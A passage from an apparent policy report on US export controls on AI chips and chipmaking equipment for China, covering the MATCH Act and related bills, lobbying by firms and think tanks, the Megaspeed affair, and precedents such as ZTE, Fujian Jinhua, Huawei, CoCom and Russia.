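- A ban on tools that BIS already regards as chokepoints but restricts only for certain fabs. These include all DUV lithography machines.
- A ban on all equipment that can process 300-millimetre wafers, the large discs that every advanced fab uses.

The wafer rule would go well beyond MATCH, whose countrywide ban concentrates on tools that China can't make. Most fabs that make chips at 90 nanometres or below use 300-millimetre wafers, so the rule would also hit plants making ordinary chips for cars and appliances. McGuire welcomes this because he fears that China will dominate the market for older chips as it has dominated solar panels. Someone who wants only to slow Chinese AI could reasonably object to giving up a great deal of trade to stop production that has little to do with AI.

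Washington also restricts components for chipmaking machines, such as vacuum pumps, power generators, gas-delivery units and precision stages. Toolmakers often design their machines to accept these parts from more than one supplier. Most Chinese toolmakers are on the US Entity List, which blocks American parts, but suppliers in Japan and other allied countries remain largely free to sell to them. An American pump supplier therefore loses the order, while its Chinese customer may be able to buy a Japanese pump instead and lose very little.

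McGuire would extend the Foreign Direct Product Rule to all Chinese toolmakers to cut off their supply of foreign components too. The case for this gets stronger as the ban on finished machines tightens, because Chinese fabs that can't buy from Applied Materials or Tokyo Electron have to buy from Chinese toolmakers. Foreign components would help those toolmakers meet the demand.

To bring in the allies, McGuire would suspend 33 countries' exemptions from the American rules on foreign-made equipment until each country adopts equivalent controls. He says Washington built its 2022 coalition for export controls on Russia in broadly the same way. To restrict servicing, he would use General Prohibition 10, the existing ban on dealing in goods after an export violation. BIS would announce that the listed advanced fabs have probably obtained equipment illegally or will probably use it to make chips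 in violation of the controls. Foreign engineers would then need an American licence to work on the machines there. McGuire thinks that without such a step, China may be able to keep making 7-nanometre chips for the foreseeable future.

His evidence that wider extraterritorial rules would work is thin. He points out that US toolmakers slowed their sales to restricted Chinese fabs in the three months after the December 2024 rules. But the response of American companies to rules that exempted the Netherlands and Japan is weak evidence of what ASML would do if Washington ordered it to stop a sale that the Dutch government allowed.

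One of his proposals goes beyond an export ban and would require any fab in the world that uses American equipment to give up Chinese equipment. This would keep Chinese toolmakers from building a customer base abroad while facing little foreign competition at home.

Much of the disagreement with McGuire is over whether tighter controls make China catch up faster. He says China is already moving up "as fast as possible", in which case a wider ban adds little to its motivation and takes away tools it needs. That may well be true of the government, but Chinese fabs also choose what to buy, and CSIS argues that the controls pushed them towards domestic suppliers they had long avoided. Toolmakers learn a lot from having their machines in a working production line, so controls could speed up Chinese toolmaking even if Beijing's determination never changed.

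### Other think tanks and the critics

Several other organisations endorsed the MATCH Act in April 2026, in statements that Senator Pete Ricketts's office published. The Institute for Progress, which works on technology policy, supports controls on chipmaking tools because it thinks they preserve the American lead in AI computing power. FDD Action, the advocacy arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, is more concerned with the diversion of critical technologies. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) objects to the gap between American and allied rules. AEI's later report on lithography goes further and favours countrywide denial.

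They differ on how much to rely on compulsion. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wants Washington to work with partners first and impose extraterritorial controls second. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation says more bluntly that foreign suppliers have been free to "free ride, backfill, or slow-roll their alignment" while the United States bore the costs. The bill's sponsors collected these short statements, and none includes an estimate of how many chips the bill would stop China from making. The endorsements are also for the April version, which was stricter than the one now in the defence bill.

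Some of these groups share a funder, Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. It gave CSET $55 million to get started in 2019 and has also funded the Institute for Progress. The foundation has long treated advanced AI as a serious risk. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic, an AI company that favours tight chip controls.

Critics of a full embargo make two arguments. Those who want narrow controls accept that Washington should withhold the most advanced tools and chips, but think a wider ban would cost American firms revenue and shield Chinese suppliers from American competition. Those who want sales to continue argue that Chinese developers who build on American chips stay dependent on American technology.

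The second argument has weakened for AI chips. Sales can create dependence only if Beijing allows them, and Beijing held back the H200 for months after Washington agreed to license it. The dependence argument is more plausible for chipmaking equipment, because Chinese fabs have kept buying foreign tools in large quantities, although those purchases also expand China's capacity.

### A divided administration

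The Trump administration has not settled on one purpose for the controls. In July 2025, after Washington agreed to allow H20 sales again, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the restriction a "negotiating chip" in trade talks with Beijing, which implies that Washington could loosen controls in return for concessions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology while keeping the best chips from them. That commercial reasoning would justify selling the H20 even if China offered nothing in return.

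The administration was also divided over better chips. Before Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, Nvidia wanted permission to sell Blackwell chips to China. The Wall Street Journal reported that Lutnick, trade representative Jamieson Greer and secretary of state Marco Rubio advised Trump against it. Rubio was also acting national security adviser. Trump did not approve Blackwell, but less than six weeks after the meeting he approved the H200.

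Banks and Warren both backed the GAIN AI Act, which would have put American buyers of AI chips ahead of Chinese ones. The Senate included it in its version of the defence bill in October 2025. Microsoft and Amazon supported the act and stood to benefit from it, since they buy enormous numbers of AI chips for their data centres. Nvidia argued that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones and that the act would restrict competition for no reason. The White House also lobbied against the act, and negotiators left it out of the final bill in early December. Trump announced the H200 decision within days.

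The White House was still resisting chip legislation in August 2026, even though BIS had restricted supplies to Chinese chipmakers on its own authority that April. An administration can favour tough controls in a particular case and still object to a law that stops it from relaxing them later. Desai, the White House spokesman, told Roll Call in September that the administration had the "most rigorous export control regime in modern history". Even if that is true, the AI Overwatch bill would take away the president's freedom to offer Blackwell chips in a trade deal.

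### The firms

Nvidia has the most to lose from rungs 1 and 2. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He also said America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. The GAIN AI Act would have required something close to this second principle, which Nvidia accepts as an aim but opposed writing into law.

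Huang has argued that leaving China would hand the market to Chinese competitors, and has dismissed worries about military use as overblown, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*. The sales at stake were small for most of 2026, with H200s for China bringing in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter. But Nvidia is mainly interested in what it could sell there if both governments allowed it.

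Other technology companies have mostly lobbied on the same side. In September the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, led a group of trade associations in a letter asking congressional leaders to keep the chip-tracking bill out of the defence bill. They wrote that even the impression of deeper government control over American technology would do harm, because foreign customers might stop trusting it. They also argued that MATCH would undermine diplomacy. Roll Call reports that Anthropic was the notable exception to the industry's lobbying. The letter is weak evidence of what OpenAI or Google want individually, because a trade association's members don't always agree with its positions.

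In November, Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, made a similar argument in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), asking for a defence bill that would not harm the AI chip industry.

In its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, highlights six provisions that it supports, on subjects such as procurement, cybersecurity and retail crime. None of them is a chip bill, but that doesn't mean the Chamber opposes the chip bills.

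The American toolmakers, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, lose sales under any ban, but if there is one, they would much prefer that it also cover their foreign competitors. Suppose a Chinese fab wants to spend $100 million on etching machines and would choose Lam. If only the United States bans the sale, the fab may buy from Tokyo Electron instead, which gives Lam's competitor another $100 million to spend on research. If Japan bans it too, neither company gets the order.

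A toolmaker can oppose controls on its own sales but, once they are imposed, want its competitors to face the same ones. McGuire cites the Select Committee's finding that ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to Chinese buyers that American firms were barred from supplying more than tripled between 2022 and 2024. MATCH's sponsors use the phrase "level playing field" to mean equal controls on all toolmakers.

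MATCH would hold foreign toolmakers to American limits, but it would also restrict some tools that American firms can still sell to unlisted Chinese fabs. In November 2025 McGuire said China provided roughly 40% of every major equipment maker's revenue, though a year later IO+ put the share at only about a fifth for ASML. The best version of the bill for the three American toolmakers would hold ASML and Tokyo Electron to today's American limits and add no new ones. McGuire's rule on 300-millimetre wafers would be close to the worst for them, because it would take away much of their remaining Chinese business even if every ally adopted it. The sponsors' argument about fairness to American companies fits the first version much better than McGuire's rule.

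### How Megaspeed changed the politics

US authorities have investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought Nvidia's chips, over suspected diversion of chips to China. In November 2026, Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive became public. US officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, an allegation China denies. Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him as chief executive on 23 November. He told senators that he had never given her sensitive information and had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

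The affair mattered for policy partly because of how the administration responded. Trump called Huang twice while Huang was out of office, and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the board about his return, according to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*. Nvidia said input from senior levels of the government had made the board confident that his return posed no national security risk. Members of Congress who already thought the White House was too close to Nvidia had a new reason to take licensing decisions away from it. The Banking Committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

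Republicans also became more willing to defy the president. On 24 November Talking Points Memo reported that many of them expected tighter controls, possibly with enough votes to override a veto. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, called Megaspeed "just the tip of the iceberg". Tim Scott chairs the Banking Committee, which is responsible for export controls in the Senate. He first backed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

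At that day's hearing, Huang conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, though in May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of diversion. This made it harder for the industry to argue that the chip-tracking bill addressed an imaginary problem.

However, the Megaspeed affair has much less to do with chipmaking equipment. Scott's opening statement in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) covers smuggling, intermediaries in other countries and remote access, but doesn't mention lithography or allied toolmakers. Nothing about the affair shows that ASML should stop servicing machines at SMIC. MATCH benefited because it was advancing alongside the other two bills, and Shepardson and Freifeld report that all three gained momentum together.

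The coalition predates the Megaspeed scandal. All three bills had cleared committee by large margins and entered the Senate's defence package months before it. The scandal made them politically riskier to block. Even if the defence bill fails, pressure from the scandal may last into 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress. Kevin Cramer, a Republican on the Banking Committee, already calls Warren its chairman and expects her and several Republican colleagues to pursue Nvidia even if Trump tries to protect it.

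## What happened when firms and countries were cut off completely

No government has cut off an economy of China's size from advanced chips and the machines that make them. The nearest precedents involve single companies and smaller economies. Between 2018 and 2020, Washington cut off three Chinese companies from much of the technology they depended on: the telecoms equipment makers ZTE and Huawei, and the memory chipmaker Fujian Jinhua. Western governments restricted computer exports to the Soviet bloc for more than four decades, and they have banned most chip sales to Russia since 2022. This section also covers the tighter US satellite rules of 1999 because of their effect on American suppliers, whose foreign competitors could still sell.

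### ZTE, 2018

ZTE lost its American suppliers as a punishment. In March 2017 it agreed to pay a record $1.19 billion for selling US equipment to Iran and shipping some to North Korea. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also imposed a denial order, which stops a company from receiving anything covered by US export rules, but suspended it on condition that ZTE behaved. ZTE then assured BIS that it had disciplined the employees involved. When BIS asked for details in February 2018, ZTE had not sent the promised letters of reprimand and had paid nearly all the employees their bonuses, according to the *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*. BIS activated the order on 15 April, for seven years.

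The order covered far more than advanced chips. It stopped US producers from supplying ZTE with even off-the-shelf components and commercial software, as the law firm Wiley explained in *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement* (2018). ZTE had warned BIS that such a ban "would effectively destroy the Company". Its major operations had ceased by 9 May, 24 days after the order, according to its *Inside Information Announcement* (2018).

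ZTE still had enough cash at that point, but it couldn't ship a base station with a chip missing. Foreign companies could still sell it parts that US rules didn't cover, but those were of little use without the American ones. The case therefore barely tested whether foreign suppliers would comply.

Washington and ZTE reached a new settlement in June, and the ban ended in July. ZTE replaced its entire board and senior leadership and accepted outside compliance monitors. It also accepted another suspended denial order, this one lasting ten years, as the U.S. Department of Commerce (2018) announced, so BIS can threaten ZTE with a shutdown until 2028.

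ZTE lost about 7 billion yuan ($1 billion) in 2018, which it blamed on both the shutdown and a $1 billion penalty (ZTE, 2019). Because the penalty was about as large as the whole loss, the loss is a poor measure of what three months without parts cost the company. ZTE was making money again by the last quarter of the year, according to *China's ZTE Corp lost $1 billion in 2018, despite last quarter rebound* (Jiang, 2019).

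ZTE's revenue has since grown to 133.9 billion yuan in 2025, more than 50% above its 2018 level, according to its *2025 Annual Results Announcement* (2026). 王 (2026), in *从通信设备到AI算力，中兴通讯2026年前三季度实现营收1168亿元*, reports that revenue rose a further 16% in the first nine months of 2026, though profit fell 24%, and that servers and other computing products made up 38% of sales.

The ZTE case is good evidence that a total ban on a dependent company works within weeks. It doesn't show whether such a company could survive an embargo lasting more than a few months, because the US government restored ZTE's supplies before the company had time to redesign its products or run out of money.

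The ZTE ban had a lasting effect on Beijing. China had been funding a domestic chip industry since at least 2014, but CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* describes the ban and the later Huawei listing as a landmark for Chinese security officials. After 2018, self-sufficiency in chips became a top national security priority as well as a goal of industrial policy.

### Fujian Jinhua, 2018

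The Jinhua case is the closest of the three to an embargo on chipmaking equipment. Jinhua was building a $6 billion plant in south-eastern China to make DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. In October 2018 it had about 1,000 staff and a pilot line producing 5,000 usable wafers a month. It was months away from full-scale production, planned at 60,000 wafers a month.

The U.S. Department of Commerce put Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List on 30 October, citing partly commercial reasons. According to its *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018), the plant's output probably relied on American technology and threatened the long-term viability of US memory suppliers. The Justice Department also charged Jinhua with stealing trade secrets from Micron.

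Applied Materials' staff left on the day of the ban, and KLA and Lam Research recalled their engineers. ASML followed within days and abandoned its work on a second production line. On 31 October Jinhua's Taiwanese technology partner, United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), suspended its research for the company. According to Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions* (2018), many Jinhua employees didn't know the foreign engineers were leaving until they had gone.

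ASML and UMC, two of the non-American companies Jinhua needed most, left almost as quickly as the American ones. Their withdrawals are important for judging an embargo because the Entity List binds foreign firms only when their goods fall under US rules. ASML has never explained publicly how it reached its decision. UMC was a defendant in the same criminal case, which gave it a reason to withdraw that most suppliers would not have.

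Jinhua looked for replacements in Japan and South Korea, and the Chinese toolmaker Naura kept delivering machines. Jinhua also hoped for a political rescue. Some workers had heard that ZTE got its reprieve because Xi asked Trump for it, and they expected Beijing to protect a plant that had received so much state money.

Jinhua was not rescued. It has since made small batches of low-grade DRAM with help from Huawei, according to the market research firm TrendForce. TechInsights' *JHICC CA4S8G16V 8Gb DDR4 Memory Functional Analysis* (2025) describes one of its chips, an older type of memory made on a 25-nanometre process. But Wübbeke (2026), in *China's DRAM makers find opportunity as global memory supply stays tight*, judged in February that sanctions, legal disputes and isolation from foreign partners had largely halted Jinhua's development. That was more than seven years after the ban and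 during a memory shortage, when buyers should have welcomed new suppliers.

In February 2024 an American judge acquitted Jinhua of all charges after a trial without a jury. Air Freight News' *Chinese chipmaker cleared in US criminal trade secrets case* adds that Jinhua and Micron had already settled their dispute, and that UMC had pleaded guilty in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. By the time it was acquitted, Jinhua had missed more than five years of development.

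CXMT gives a rough idea of what Jinhua might have become. Both began in 2016 as state-backed DRAM projects, and in late 2018 analysts at Samsung Securities thought CXMT might be the next to face sanctions. Washington left CXMT alone for years, and by the second quarter of 2026 the company had 10% of the world DRAM market (Zhang, 2026, *Chinese memory chipmaker narrows gap to global top three*).

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of losing tools, because Jinhua also lost its technology partner and CXMT might have been the better company anyway. American toolmakers also began withdrawing staff from CXMT's fabs in February 2025, after BIS issued new export controls, and TrendForce's *CXMT’s Rapid Expansions Impacted by US Export Controls* (2025) forecast lower output as a result. CXMT kept growing, but by then it had working production lines and several years of experience, while Jinhua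 had neither when its suppliers left.

The two histories also show that the fate of one company may matter little to the country. The ban stopped Jinhua, but China still got a large DRAM maker.

### Huawei, 2019 to 2026

Huawei had more money and better engineers than either ZTE or Jinhua, and Washington cut it off in stages. The Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in May 2019, citing sales to Iran and obstruction of the investigation into them. The listing still let Intel, Qualcomm and Xilinx sell Huawei many advanced chips that they made outside the United States. Huawei was also using American software to design replacements, which TSMC and other foreign foundries made with American tools.

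In May 2020 BIS applied the Foreign Direct Product Rule to chips designed by Huawei or its chip subsidiary, HiSilicon. Huawei could still buy foreign chips designed by other companies, and it built an enormous stockpile of them. In August BIS extended the rule to any chip made with US technology and sold to Huawei, and TSMC stopped supplying the company.

Huawei rushed to buy chips in the fifteen months between the first listing and the August 2020 rule, which helped cut its cash flow by 61.5% in 2020, to $5.4 billion, according to Fortune (2021). Even after the August rule, the ban was not total. Commerce approved 113 licences, worth $61 billion, for Huawei's suppliers between November 2020 and April 2021, according to a Reuters count cited by CSIS. The $61 billion is an upper limit on sales, and the licences generally covered less advanced chips.

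Huawei was still severely damaged. Its revenue fell 29% in 2021, including drops of 50% in its consumer business and only 7% in equipment for phone networks, according to TechNode (2022). A phone business needs tens of millions of up-to-date processors every year. Networks need far fewer, so Huawei saved its stockpile for them and for its most expensive phones. It also raised money by selling businesses, including Honor and a server division, which helps explain why its profit rose 76% in 2021 even though its sales fell.

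In early 2023 Huawei hoped to sell 30 million phones that year, down from 240 million in 2019. The loss of chips explains only part of this drop. Google had withdrawn its Android services from new Huawei phones after the 2019 listing, and buyers outside China soon lost interest. Huawei's international phone shipments were already down 41% in the last quarter of 2020, when it still had chips in stock.

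The recovery began on 29 August 2023, when Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a 5G phone with a 7-nanometre processor that HiSilicon had designed and SMIC had made. Chinese state media presented it as proof that the sanctions had failed. The phone certainly showed that Huawei had found a new supplier. But that supplier depended on the same foreign technology that Huawei could no longer buy for itself:

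- SMIC made the processor with tools from Applied Materials and Lam Research, as Koc and Hawkins (2024), in *U.S. chipmaking gear helped make the advanced processor*, reported.
- HiSilicon most likely designed it with pirated American software, in the view of industry officials whom CSIS interviewed.
- The memory came from SK Hynix, which said it had stopped dealing with Huawei and was investigating how the chips got there.

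SMIC had bought much of its equipment legally. The 10-nanometre restriction in its Entity List terms covered only items "uniquely required" to make such advanced chips. Almost no tool qualified, because nearly all can also make 14-nanometre chips. Suppliers pointed this out in their licence applications, which Commerce often approved.

The Mate 60 Pro's 7-nanometre processor brought Huawei back to a level it had reached in late 2018, when it and Apple were the only companies selling phones with 7-nanometre processors. Apple launched a phone with a 3-nanometre processor a few weeks after the Mate 60 Pro appeared.

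By 2026 Huawei had regained most of its sales but not its place at the leading edge. Its 2025 revenue of 880.9 billion yuan was the second highest in its history (Yicai Global's *Huawei Sees Revenue Growth Slow in 2025 as Earnings Remain ‘Steady’*). Revenue had taken five years to return to roughly its 2020 level. It rose another 9.6% in the first half of 2026, but profit fell 36% because components cost more, the product mix changed and Huawei spent more on research (Telecompaper's *Huawei profits fall in H1 on revenues up 10%*).

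Huawei has also regained first place in the Chinese phone market, with about 21% of shipments in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei grows as China’s smartphone shipments fall 15.4% in third quarter* (2026). But that share amounted to 12.2 million phones, and at that rate Huawei would sell about 49 million a year in China, a fifth of what it sold worldwide in 2019.

Its processors have improved as well. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found that SMIC made the Kirin 9030, which Huawei put in a phone in late 2025, on a process more advanced than its earlier 7-nanometre ones. According to the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, SMIC can now pack transistors about as densely as TSMC does on its N6 process, but it needs many more printing steps and its costs are higher. The best version of the chip performs like those in leading Android phones from three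 years earlier and uses noticeably more power for the same work.

Huawei recovered because other Chinese companies could still buy what it could not. SMIC, for example, used American tools to make Huawei's chips. A ban on the whole of China would apply to those companies too. If the US and its allies had stopped supplying and servicing every Chinese fab in 2020, Huawei would have had to wait for Chinese toolmakers to catch up, and the Mate 60 Pro would probably have come much later or sold in much smaller numbers.

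### The Soviet bloc, 1949 to 1994

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, to agree on what they would not sell to communist countries. Its members eventually included Japan and most of NATO. For most of its existence, nearly every country that could build a modern computer belonged to it, and each member could veto another's request for an exception. CoCom is the closest case to rung 4 because its ban covered a whole group of countries and bound most foreign suppliers.

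Restricted technology still got past CoCom's controls. Members approved many exceptions, especially during détente in the 1970s. Neutral countries such as Sweden and Austria never joined, and Soviet agents used front companies to buy computers and chipmaking equipment. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. The sales became public only in 1987.

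Estimates of the Soviet lag in computing mostly fall between five and ten years. IBM announced its System/360 family of mainframes in 1964. Soviet planners decided later in the decade to copy it, and their first copies went into production in about 1972. *Chip War* (2022), by the historian Chris Miller, cites a 1985 CIA study that found Soviet copies of Intel and Motorola processors were consistently about five years behind the originals.

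If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, a country that stays five years behind has chips with less than a fifth as many transistors as the leader's. These estimates also measure only when the first Soviet copy appeared. They leave out how many chips the Soviet Union could make and how well they worked, which were greater weaknesses.

It is much harder to say how much of the lag CoCom caused. Soviet factories had no large consumer market to sell to, and their managers had more reason to meet production quotas than to improve quality. Copying foreign designs also guaranteed that the Soviet Union would be behind. The embargo probably made these problems worse by denying Soviet fabs precise and reliable equipment, but there was no Soviet computer industry with free access to Western tools to compare against.

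China is in a stronger position. It has a huge consumer electronics industry, private chip companies that compete with one another, and many engineers who trained at foreign firms. It already owns a large stock of modern foreign tools. But a leading-edge fab today depends on a handful of suppliers for machines far more complex than anything CoCom controlled.

### Russia since 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 led to the fastest and broadest chip embargo so far. The United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all restricted sales within days or weeks. Washington applied the Foreign Direct Product Rule to all of Russia and exempted partners that adopted similar controls. McGuire cites this approach as the model for chipmaking equipment.

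The ban hit Russia's processor designers hardest. Baikal Electronics and MCST had relied on TSMC to make their chips, and TSMC stopped. Russia's fabs were generations too old to take over the work.

Russia could still get ordinary chips. Missiles, drones and vehicles mostly use cheap, fairly old components that distributors sell worldwide. Imports fell sharply in the first months of the war, but then traders in Hong Kong, mainland China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates began to fill the gap. Nikkei Asia examined Russian customs records for large chip shipments between the invasion and the end of 2022. About 70% of the shipments carried the names of American chipmakers, and three-quarters of those came from Hong Kong or mainland China.

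According to the KSE Institute, a research centre in Kyiv, Russia imported about $2.5 billion of semiconductors in 2022, up from $1.8 billion in 2021. The institute also tracks a wider group of "battlefield goods", which includes chips and other electronics found in Russian weapons. In the first ten months of 2023, imports of those goods were only about 10% below their pre-invasion level.

Part of the rise in these dollar figures reflects higher prices. Researchers at the Bank of Finland found that between 2021 and 2024, Chinese exporters raised their prices for controlled goods by an average of 87% for buyers in Russia, but by 9% for buyers of the same goods elsewhere. The embargo therefore worked rather like a heavy tax, and Russia got less for its money.

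Russia could do this because China, the world's largest exporter of electronics, chose not to join the embargo, but China would have no such neighbour. Some of the goods would also be harder to smuggle. A trader can send a box of microcontrollers through three countries without attracting attention, whereas a lithography machine fills several lorries and needs the manufacturer's engineers to install it. AI chips fall in between, since they are small enough to smuggle, but a large data centre needs tens of thousands of them. Russia's experience is therefore most relevant to rungs 1 and 2 and to the small quantities of chips that a weapons programme needs, and much less relevant to equipment.

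### American satellites after 1999

In the satellite case, the United States imposed a ban that its allies did not copy. In the mid-1990s two American manufacturers, Loral and Hughes, gave Chinese engineers technical help after Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites failed. Congress responded by moving commercial satellites and their parts onto the munitions list, effective March 1999. Exports to any country then needed the same kind of licence as weapons, and sales to China effectively stopped.

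European governments had no equivalent rule. The French company Alcatel designed communications satellites without parts on the American munitions list and sold them to Chinese customers, who could then launch them on cheap Chinese rockets. One of these satellites, Chinasat 6B, went into orbit in July 2007.

American companies' share of the world market for commercial satellites fell from well over half in the late 1990s to around two-fifths a decade later. Manufacturers blamed the export rules, which surely contributed, because even customers in friendly countries disliked the delays. The telecoms crash of 2000 and European governments' support for their own industry also contributed. In January 2013 Congress allowed looser controls for most commercial satellites but kept the ban on China.

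The European satellites turned out to contain some controlled American parts. In 2013 the US supplier Aeroflex paid $8 million to settle charges over unlicensed exports of components, some of which had ended up in Chinese satellites. Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, then gave up the product line, which it had been selling to China for years.

An American ban on chipmaking equipment without allied support (rung 3) would put ASML and Tokyo Electron in Alcatel's position. Replacing American parts would be harder for them than it was for Alcatel, because a lithography machine has so many specialised ones. MATCH's presumption about embedded chips would make it harder still.

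### Comparing the cases

| Case | Foreign availability | Allied compliance | Target's own industry | Speed of effect | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE | Low for vital US parts | Barely tested | Large in telecoms, dependent on US parts | Weeks | Ended after three months |
| Fujian Jinhua | Low | High; ASML and UMC withdrew | One pilot line | Days | Still largely stalled in 2026 |
| Huawei | High until August 2020, then low | High after August 2020 | Excellent chip design, with SMIC as a foundry | One to two years | Phones returned in 2023; processors still behind |
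| Soviet bloc | Low | Fairly high, with leaks | Large but inefficient | Gradual | Lag persisted for decades |
| Russia | High, through China and Hong Kong | High among allies | Small and old | Weeks | Most imports recovered within about a year, at higher prices |
| US satellites | High, from Europe | Low | Chinese industry still developing | Several years | Ban on China persists; US firms lost market share |

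In several of these cases, a sudden cut-off seems to have done immediate harm that faded when the target had time, money and other suppliers. This pattern needs some qualification.

The first half holds only when the ban is sudden and covers something the target can't do without. ZTE and Jinhua had almost no warning and stopped within weeks. Huawei had more than a year, and its worst losses came in 2021, two years after the original listing. The time that MATCH gives allies to align would also let Chinese fabs stockpile equipment. Huawei used up its chips as it sold phones, but a machine lasts for years, so warning would help a fab more than it helped Huawei, unless the ban also covers servicing.

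The claim that the harm fades is weaker. ZTE recovered because Washington lifted the ban, so its recovery doesn't support the claim. Jinhua had billions in state backing, a Chinese toolmaker willing to supply it and more than seven years, but it still made little progress. Money and time were evidently not enough without a technology partner and a production line that already worked.

YMTC had both experience and warning before it was cut off. By 2021 it had more than 800 staff working full time on removing American products from its supply chain. Washington put it on the Entity List in December 2022. According to CSIS, the controls forced it to abandon a planned 232-layer memory chip, perhaps only temporarily. Three people told Nikkei Asia that YMTC has since largely overcome the restrictions by making memory with less advanced machines (*China's CXMT and YMTC to massively expand memory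 output amid global crunch*, carried by KrASIA). One of them works for a YMTC supplier and may be flattering a customer. If the three are right, a company that can already make a product well has a much better chance of surviving a cut-off than one that is still learning.

The availability of other suppliers matters most for a full embargo, because the embargo's purpose is to remove them. Russia could buy through Chinese traders, Chinese satellite operators could turn to Alcatel, and Huawei could turn to SMIC. The Soviet bloc had the fewest alternatives, and its lag lasted longest. That supports the advocates' view that an embargo that binds the allies would do more lasting damage than today's controls. But the evidence is weak, because it is a single case and the Soviet economy had many other problems.

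Six cases are also too few to separate one cause from another. They differ in all five columns of the table, so Jinhua's failure could be due to ASML's departure, UMC's departure or the company's own inexperience, and the record does not show which. Governments did not choose these targets at random either. BIS cut off ZTE because it had lied to investigators, and Jinhua when it was months from mass production and unusually exposed. Such cases make cut-offs look powerful. Huawei attracted attention because it was so capable, and its recovery may make cut-offs look weaker than they would be against an average company.

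These cases differ from a full embargo on China most in size. When Washington cut off one Chinese company, customers, engineers and government money could move to another, as they did from Jinhua to CXMT. A countrywide ban would hit every Chinese company at once and leave none with normal access to foreign tools. But China as a whole has resources that none of the cut-off companies had, including hundreds of installed lithography machines, dozens of toolmakers and a government that can retaliate. None of the six cases shows which of these differences would matter more.

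## What China has bought and built under partial controls

Chinese companies can still buy most kinds of chipmaking equipment, and they have bought a great deal of it since 2022. China's imports of this equipment reached a record $51.1 billion in 2025, 4% more than in 2024, according to *China’s Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment (SME) Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* (2026) by Silverado, a Washington think tank. Chinese equipment makers have also grown quickly, but China still makes few advanced chips.

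### What five toolmakers sold

The most detailed account of who bought the equipment comes from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which published the results of an eleven-month investigation in October 2025. The committee obtained sales data from Applied Materials, ASML, KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron for their fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. It showed each company its draft findings but did not verify their sales figures or look for illegal sales.

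The five companies sold $38 billion of equipment and services to China in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. China's share of their worldwide revenue rose from about 25% to 39%. The sales totals are a little rough because the companies' fiscal years end at different times and the committee converted euros and yen at one fixed rate, but neither problem could explain such a large increase.

State-owned companies provided 69% of the toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024. Eight customers appeared in every toolmaker's top 30 in China, and the committee classed five of them as restricted: SMIC's Beijing company, the memory maker YMTC, and three firms that work with Huawei (SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn). "Restricted" here covers companies on the Entity List, on a Pentagon list of firms with military ties, or on a Treasury list that only limits investment, so it includes CXMT even though CXMT can buy American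 equipment.

The committee also counted sales to companies that were already restricted at the time of purchase. The three American toolmakers' sales to these companies fell by 56% between 2022 and 2024, to $786 million. In 2024 ASML sold these companies $2.98 billion of goods and Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion. Tokyo Electron's sales are better evidence that foreign firms took over business the Americans lost, because it competes directly with Applied Materials and Lam, while ASML has no American rival in lithography.

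American officials approved many sales too. Between January 2021 and December 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its affiliates. BIS approved 110, refused 22, and either returned or had not yet decided the other 64. The committee thinks these machines were very likely not the most advanced kind.

It made nine recommendations. Several reappeared a month later in McGuire's testimony, including the countrywide bans on DUV immersion machines and 300-millimetre tools, the limits on components and servicing, and the rule against using Chinese tools alongside American or allied ones. The committee would let BIS license a tool for 300-millimetre wafers if a Chinese company already made a comparable one in quantity. It would also:

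- put any Chinese company making logic chips at 45 nanometres or below on the Entity List, where the present threshold is 16 or 14;
- require toolmakers to track their machines' locations and inspect customers' fabs;
- write limits on ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales into trade deals with the European Union and Japan;
- pay whistleblowers, and give BIS more money and staff.

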